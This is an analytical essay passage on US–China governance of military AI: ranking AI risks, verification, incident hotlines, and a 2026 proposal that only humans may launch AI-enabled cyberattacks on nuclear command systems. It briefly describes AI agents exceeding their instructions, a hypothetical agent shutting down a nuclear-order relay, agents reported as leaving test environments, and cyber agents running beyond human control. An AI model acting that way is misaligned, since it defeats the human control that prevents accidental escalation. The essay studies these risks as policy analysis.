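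Counting scenarios avoids this problem but has others. Sisson says the counts will be incomplete because people cannot foresee every scenario. The counts are also easy to inflate. An expert who treats a collision by day and a collision by night as two scenarios has doubled the count without finding a new danger. Even without such double counting, the total may mostly reflect which systems people have thought about most.

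Maturity is easier to judge, at least for systems that are nearly finished, although Sisson notes that governments would have to keep updating their forecasts. But maturity doesn't measure harm, so a government that strictly followed this criterion would negotiate about patrol boats before it negotiated about nuclear warning systems.

Sisson allows governments to use any of the methods while giving priority to the systems that would hurt civilians most, to ignore severity, or to combine several criteria. In the example, multiplying the number of scenarios by the deaths in each gives 600 for patrol boats, 60,000 for drone swarms and 50 million for early warning, which moves early warning from last place to first. Once severity counts in proportion to deaths, anything connected with nuclear weapons will tend to rank first whatever the other numbers are. That ranking may well be right, but the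 rest of the method then contributes little to it.

She does not recommend one of the three over the others. She sees no basis for confidence that any of them would reduce crises more than the rest, and she thinks governments should not use that uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing.

### Kahl and the problem of verification

Kahl calls the framework useful, but he thinks the harder problem comes after the two sides have agreed on priorities. Arms control is difficult when inspectors cannot easily tell a military technology from a civilian one, and the same AI software, such as a hacking tool, may be on both military and civilian networks. It is also hard to tell which military systems use AI, since a drone that uses it can look just like one that does not. Inspectors could learn more by looking inside the drone, but they might also learn how to defeat it, so a government has good reason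 to refuse them access.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) compare this with nuclear arms control. Moscow once had two missiles that looked identical, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. AI has no equivalent of this test. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside AI models, but their methods cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

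Fujimoto and Benz also compare military AI to biological weapons. The convention that bans those weapons still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation, partly because most of the research also has peaceful uses. They expect verification to be even harder for military AI, because software is intangible and changes quickly. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese member of the dialogue, said at the Brookings webinar that states already accuse each other of breaking rules for cyberspace because compliance is so hard to verify.

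*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more hopeful, concluding that verifying many agreements on AI is probably feasible, given enough political will and some participation from the inspected countries. But that conclusion is mainly about developing advanced AI, which requires large numbers of specialised chips that inspectors could look for, while the software on a patrol boat might need only a few. Fujimoto and Benz want to know whether limits on computing power could work for military AI, but they present the link between computing power and military danger as a hypothesis to test.

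The stakes are high because, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out, a state may refuse to limit its own AI if it cannot trust its rivals to do the same. Kahl therefore looks for measures that would be worth taking even without full verification. His suggestions include:

- a shared classification of AI failures and incidents
- exchanges of principles for testing military AI, and of documents on the process, but not of the code
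- notice of peacetime exercises that use AI, such as those with drone swarms, followed by a report on the safety lessons
- a standard procedure for making contact when an AI-enabled system does something unintended
- checks that a voice or message on an official channel is real and not an AI fake
- human approval before any use of weapons in peacetime encounters between the two militaries
- a promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems (NC3)

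Some of these measures would have helped in the patrol boat incident. Country A could have used a contact procedure to explain that it had lost control of the boat, and a way to authenticate the call would at least have told Country B who was speaking. The rule on human approval would not have helped, because the boat never fired a weapon.

Verification still matters for parts of the list. Country B would notice if Country A held a large exercise without giving notice. But it could not see whether an officer had approved a particular shot, and it might not detect a secret intrusion into NC3 for years. Kahl's most modest proposals are therefore the easiest to rely on, while the two governments would largely have to take each other's word on his most important ones.

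### Sun's error logs and red lines

Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, wants to rank systems by a mixture of methods. He agrees that nobody can calculate the probabilities, because there is too little data on real failures of military AI. He finds maturity the most workable criterion but worries that an "immature" technology could suddenly come into use, so he would start with systems close to deployment and keep watching the others. This is sensible, but it leaves open what to do when the methods conflict. In the table above, it would put patrol boats first and nuclear early warning on a watch list, which few people would be comfortable with.

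His more original suggestion is to log errors in detail. For faults that engineers can understand, such as bad data or a disconnected sensor, the log would record the type of failure and its impact. For faults they cannot explain, such as a drone misidentifying a target, regular reports would record how far the system's behaviour departed from what they expected. Over time, the logs could show which failures come from the model and which from outside conditions. They might also supply some of the data that a risk ranking lacks.

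Logs would be less useful in the middle of a crisis. Country A could show logs of its boat receiving distorted signals, but Country B might suspect that someone had edited them. To address this, Sun proposes that crisis channels include technical ways to distinguish a real failure from a hostile act. He does not explain how they would work, and an effective method would face the secrecy problem that Kahl describes.

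Sun also wants different rules for different systems. He thinks a person should approve or supervise decisions in nuclear command and in choosing targets for lethal attacks, while some surveillance and supply systems could eventually run without constant human control. He warns that human control is often a formality that gives the person little chance to intervene. The model sorts crises by what went wrong and leaves out whether anyone was in a position to stop it.

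He thinks technical measures will fail without political agreement, so he calls for "red lines" that would put some military uses of AI strictly off limits. He does not specify which uses. He also suggests notice of deployments and joint crisis simulations. By June 2026 he had become more cautious about military cooperation. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, he advised the two governments to build on principles they had already accepted, such as human control of nuclear weapons, instead of rushing into substantive military talks. He also called a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic.

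Sun proposes sorting risks by who starts them, including people who do not work for any government. This would fill a gap in Sisson's list, which covers technical failures and government uses but has no obvious place for a terrorist group that hijacks a military drone.

### Xiao and the lack of trust

Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, praises Sisson's ranking as a good way to begin a technical conversation, but doubts whether the two governments are ready to have it. Like Scharre in 2019, she describes the competition over AI as a security dilemma. China sees American export controls and talk of "winning the AI race" as attempts to hold it back. She writes mostly about what Washington has done and spends little time on why China's military growth might alarm Americans.

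She writes that rebuilding basic mutual trust is the only viable way forward. She suggests that the two countries stop treating AI as a contest that only one can win, agree on which areas are too sensitive for cooperation, avoid constantly adding to that list, and work together on less sensitive areas such as AI safety.

Trust probably does not have to come before cooperation. R. David Edelman, an American participant in the dialogue, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the dialogue rests on mutual interest and that the two governments do not trust each other on these issues. Kahl points out that the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals at the height of the Cold War. The dialogue itself is a small example of trust growing out of cooperation. Meserole says that private meetings, and dinners on the side, built confidence among the experts while relations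 between their governments were poor.

Xiao may not really disagree, since she thinks that technical discussions can themselves reduce misperceptions. Her argument is strongest for commitments that are hard to verify. Two rivals can notify each other of exercises out of self-interest, because each can see whether the other complies. But neither can easily check what a computer is doing inside the other's command centre, so a promise about that requires more trust than they have.

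### Sisson's answer

Sisson accepts in a closing comment that the model leaves out the technical detail and the political setting. She says she did this on purpose, because discussions of military AI tend to be either so technical that decision makers cannot follow them or so abstract that no general principles emerge. She also thinks too many start from particular events, real or imagined. Her deductive model starts from general categories, and she asks people to think about concepts and values. Its purpose is "not to prove or to predict" but to be useful when politics allows.

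This is a fair answer to the complaint that the model is incomplete. A simple model can help people think even if it predicts nothing, and this one usefully distinguishes what starts a crisis from what the other side sees. The answer is weaker as a reply to Kahl, because a better-organised discussion does not make an AI-enabled drone easier to identify.

It also does not deal with the problem that Sisson herself raised. If no ranking method is better than another, the two governments have no reason on the merits to choose the same one. An arbitrary choice can still be worth making, as when a country decides which side of the road to drive on, but governments would care much more about the ranking method than drivers do about the side of the road. A country with many patrol boats in service would object to ranking by maturity, and one developing drone swarms would object to counting scenarios.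 Each could defend its preference as reasonable, and they would be arguing about methods instead of weapons.

The claim that the model is "useful" is also hard to test. One sign would be that American and Chinese experts who used it agreed on priorities more easily than before. CISS reported that the dialogue's November 2025 round in Dubai concentrated on a related subject, a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers (CISS 2025), and that participants returned to it in Munich in February 2026 (CISS 2026). Neither report mentions Sisson's model or a ranking that both sides had accepted.

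Governments may not need a general method for ranking the dangers of AI before they start agreeing on measures to reduce them. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons in 2024 without first agreeing on such a method. Other measures would be worth having under any of Sisson's methods. For instance, a procedure for reporting malfunctions in uncrewed vehicles would help with both patrol boats and drone swarms, and the two countries could negotiate it without deciding which was the greater danger.

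## Human control of AI-enabled cyberattacks: the 2026 proposal

Governments could also promise, without first ranking the dangers of AI, to leave certain decisions to people. Sisson proposed such a promise for cyberattacks in *Advancing human control of military AI*, which Brookings published about two weeks before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. Her co-author, Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, had also taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. They give separate American and Chinese perspectives, so neither necessarily endorses the other's ideas.

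According to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Sisson argued that only humans should have the authority to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks between the US and China on the other's nuclear command systems (NC3) or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or come under an intruder's control. The country under attack might then be unable to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack, and could have only minutes to decide how to respond.

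An AI system could exceed its instructions without any technical fault. In a hypothetical case, a commander tells an AI agent to disable an air-defence network. The agent finds that the quickest way in is through a communications relay and shuts the relay down. Nobody told it that the relay also carries orders to nuclear forces. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that their agents had left test environments and reached outside systems. 陈 (2026) discussed these incidents alongside the US–China talks in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*, a report for the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV.

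Cyber agents may also be harder to stop than armed drones. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) points out that a physical weapon still depends on logistics after people lose control of it. A drone runs out of fuel, but software can keep running on any computer it can reach. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, warns that fully automated cyberattacks would make it harder for people to de-escalate.

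Sisson's 2026 rule is narrower than the ban on attacking NC3 that she called for in 2021. A president could obey the rule and still order an AI-enabled attack on China's nuclear command. The two are compatible, so she may well still want the ban.

Sisson's rule may be easier for Washington to accept than a ban. Jiang, in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (May 2026), describes a long-standing American strategy called "left of launch", which aims to stop enemy missiles before they fire, partly through cyber operations against command systems. A ban would rule out much of this strategy, while Sisson's rule would only require a person to give the order. For the same reason, the rule would do little to reassure Chinese officers who fear a deliberate American attack more than an accidental one.

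### What counts as initiating an attack

Whether the rule would prevent accidents depends on what a person has to do to "initiate" an attack. The cases in this table are invented.

| What the officer does | What the AI does | Did a human initiate the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Approves an attack on one named command centre | Chooses a method and carries it out | Yes |
| Approves a campaign against military networks | Picks a target that also serves nuclear forces | Unclear |
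| Gives a standing order to retaliate against any intrusion | Detects an intrusion and strikes back within seconds | Unclear |
| Sends an agent to spy on a network | Disables the network by mistake | No |

The unclear cases matter most, because armed forces that want speed will be drawn to them. If a standing order counts as human initiation, a government could follow the rule and still let a machine start a cyber conflict with no person involved at the time. A useful rule would have to require a person to approve each specific target at the time of the attack.

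A promise cannot prevent the spying accident, because nobody decides to break the promise. The government would have to limit what its agents can do, for instance by making an agent sent to collect information unable to change anything on the network. Sisson's rule may be useful mainly because it would make commanders take such precautions.

Even a person who approves a specific attack may add little to the decision, like the national leader in Lin's example who knows only what the machine provides. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, argue that by the time an AI prompts someone to approve or veto a strike, it is far too late in the process.

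CCTV's report recounts an incident that CNN reported in September. US forces on patrol were preparing to intercept and board a merchant ship because an intelligence report said it was carrying nuclear material. Shortly before they acted, an officer checked the intelligence report and found that an analyst had written it with the help of a chatbot, which had got the cargo wrong. Human review caught the error, but people had been in charge throughout and had still come close to boarding the wrong ship. It helped that the officer had time to check, which someone approving a cyberattack during a fast exchange might not have.

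### Jiang's proposals

Jiang wants the two countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise each could use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025), from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, found little clarity about what states in general mean by human control or related phrases such as "human-in-the-loop". The glossaries from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue are a start, though they do not bind either government.

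Jiang also proposes explicit red lines. AI should never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. The red lines would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. They overlap with Sisson's rule, but Jiang names the civilian sectors, while her term "strategically important infrastructure" could mean almost anything a government chooses to include.

In his May paper, he went further on NC3, suggesting that the two countries explore a commitment not to attack the AI systems inside each other's nuclear command, whether by hacking them or by corrupting their data. The commitment would apply even to attacks ordered by a human. He recognised that parts of these networks also serve civilians or conventional forces, as do the satellites that complicate Sisson's 2021 ban. The two sides would have to work out which of these shared parts to leave alone, but a government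 that identified them all would give its rival a list of targets.

The same paper proposes that the two countries explore a ban on uncrewed vehicles carrying nuclear weapons. They would begin by keeping such vehicles out of disputed areas, including the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea, and later seek a treaty. A ban would probably be easier to monitor than a rule about software, although it would still be difficult to tell a nuclear-armed drone from an ordinary one.

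Jiang reports that some Chinese experts see a promise never to use nuclear weapons first as a way to address the cause of the danger. A country that intends only to retaliate can use a simpler command system and has more time to decide. China has made this promise and the United States has not, so the argument favours existing Chinese policy. Jiang acknowledges that it depends on a second-strike capability that both sides trust.

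### Could anyone verify human control?

A country under cyberattack sees malicious code, stolen passwords and failing equipment, which look much the same whether an officer or a program chose the target. A person could have approved the attack beforehand even if its speed might suggest that an AI was running it. Jiang notes that it is hard enough to establish which country is responsible for a cyberattack, let alone who inside that country gave the order.

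The attacker could keep evidence of human approval by using software that runs only after two officers sign an order with cryptographic keys, and that records both signatures. The record could show that the officers approved the attack, but not that they understood it. To present this record, the attacker would also have to admit responsibility and reveal something about its methods. A missing signature would prove even less, because a government could delete the record to make a deliberate attack look like an accident.

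Checking preparations is somewhat more promising. Jiang recommends that the two countries compare how they define and maintain human control. They might exchange their written procedures for approving a cyber operation without disclosing any targets. This would reveal any large difference in doctrine, such as one country allowing standing orders that the other forbids, but it could not show whether anyone followed the procedures. Jiang concedes that his measures fall far short of credible and verifiable assurances.

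Some governments would probably follow Sisson's rule anyway, because no leader wants software that can start a war without permission. They would also lose little by following it, since an attack on nuclear command is likely to need long preparation and a few more minutes for approval would rarely ruin it. Governments would be more tempted to cheat in cyber defence, where waiting for a person could let an intruder do serious damage. Automated defences that stay inside a country's own networks don't conflict with the rule, but ones that strike back at the intruder might.

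Unfortunately, the better human control works, the more any remaining accident will look like an ordered attack. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that in any year there is a 1 per cent chance that an AI system attacks a rival's NC3 without orders, and a 0.1 per cent chance that a government orders such an attack. A country that detects an attack should then think it about 91 per cent likely to be an accident. If strict human control cuts the chance of an accident to 0.1 per cent, the total chance of an attack falls greatly, from 1.1 to 0.2 per cent, but a country that detects one should now think it as likely to be deliberate as accidental.

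### The hotline dispute

Jiang proposes a dedicated hotline between the two militaries to deal with misunderstandings over AI incidents. He worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other might mistake this for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. Over the hotline, a government could say that an operation was accidental or unauthorised, or that it was still investigating.

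The two countries already have crisis lines, but China has not always answered them. In February 2023, soon after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin called the Chinese defence minister on a hotline, but nobody picked up, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*. The American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, describes a similar failure in an earlier crisis, when China was holding an American plane and its crew. A direct link had existed since 1998, but neither the Chinese military nor the foreign ministry returned the American calls.

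Carla Freeman of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies thinks the Chinese system itself is the obstacle. She and Alison McFarland wrote about it in *Seatbelts for Speeders: Why Beijing Ignores Washington's Red Phone* (2026). In the passage Reuters quotes, she explains that Chinese officials do not want to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days or longer. Junior officers have little power to act on their own. According to Fortune (2023), Chinese leaders also suspect that hotlines let Americans talk their way out of the consequences of a provocation.

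This is a serious objection to Jiang's hotline, because he proposed it for exchanges that move too fast for people to intervene. A reply that takes days would come too late if retaliation takes minutes. The objection is weaker when an American system goes wrong, because China only has to receive the message. If a Chinese system goes wrong, someone in Beijing has to decide quickly to admit it, which is the kind of initiative Freeman says China's system discourages.

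A written message might help with the first case, because a duty officer can receive a text and pass it up without having the authority to discuss it. CCTV's report describes the original "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow as an encrypted telegraph link, which the two countries agreed to in June 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and opened that August. In his May paper, Jiang suggested new links like CATALINK, a proposed secure communication system, for extreme situations such as an attack that paralyses power and communications.

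A deliberate attacker would also claim that the attack was an accident. The claim would be more believable if the government making it also gave something up, for example by stopping the operation and telling the victim how to remove the code. Sisson's rule could discourage such an admission, because a government that admits its AI acted without orders also admits breaking the rule. An agreement could reduce this problem by treating prompt notification more leniently than concealment.

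Routine contact may matter more than the equipment. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, cite the two countries' Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which their armed forces discuss safety at sea. They think such dialogues can last if officials meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and see some practical use in attending. They want an AI version in place before a crisis. Officers who have discussed earlier incidents would at least know what a notification was supposed to mean, though China might still not answer an urgent call.

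### What the two governments have agreed

Official US–China talks on AI began before the proposals. Xi and Joe Biden's 2023 meeting in San Francisco led to an agreement to hold the talks, and officials first met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. CCTV reported that they discussed the technology's risks and global governance.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the American record quoted by Lonergan (2026) in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*. Shanahan (2025), a retired US lieutenant general, takes this to mean in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a launch. His reading is sensible, but the statement mentions only the decision, not carrying it out. It also does not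 cover cyberattacks, so Sisson's rule would apply human control to a new kind of act.

Xiao and colleagues report that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open a government dialogue on AI. An article from CISS advised the officials to start with misuse by people who do not work for any state, and listed AI-enabled cyber incidents among the first topics. Terrorists and criminals are an easier subject than the operations each country accuses the other of carrying out. Jiang mentions the "Typhoon" hacking campaigns that Washington attributes to China, and Beijing's accusation that the US National Security Agency attacked China's national time service.

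Before the September summit in Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. According to Lonergan, US officials used the meeting to propose a dialogue through which the two countries would notify each other of AI-related national security incidents. After the summit, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a round due in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

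*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements together. They are almost identical, except that the White House uses Trump's term "super intelligence" for AI. The quoted passages do not specify who will run the channel, what counts as an incident or how soon a country must report one. In its separate account of the leaders' meeting, China also said that "AI must be kept under human control", but the passages Lonergan quotes from the American account do not mention this.

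The channel resembles the hotline Jiang had proposed, but there is no good reason to credit the Brookings article with it. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV that the two sides had agreed on it in principle in May, months before the article came out, and that he understood it was already operating. A week before the summit, Reuters reported that neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals. According to Jiang, Chinese and American experts had also warned about cyberattacks on nuclear command in 2021, but their advice did not become official policy.

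Lonergan regards the September agreements as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they do not restrain either country's AI, change the balance of power, or provide any means of enforcement or verification. They might still reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. She thinks the Cold War offers some guidance, although the present rivalry and the technology bring new difficulties and opportunities. Her classification fits the incident channel better than a promise of human control, because the other side cannot observe whether humans are in control.

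Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) does not quote a joint text or a Chinese official. Bessent's account is plausible, because in March a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson publicly called for human control of all relevant weapon systems, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026).

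The understanding covers far more than the Biden–Xi statement, which was only about nuclear weapons. But Bessent described its scope in two ways. If it applies to "any" military decision, it includes every cyberattack, but if it applies only to "major" actions, a government could decide that a quiet intrusion into a power company's network was minor and discover its mistake only when the intrusion caused a blackout. "Involved" is also weaker than Sisson's "sole authority to initiate", because an officer who watches an AI choose and attack a target is involved even if the machine started the attack.
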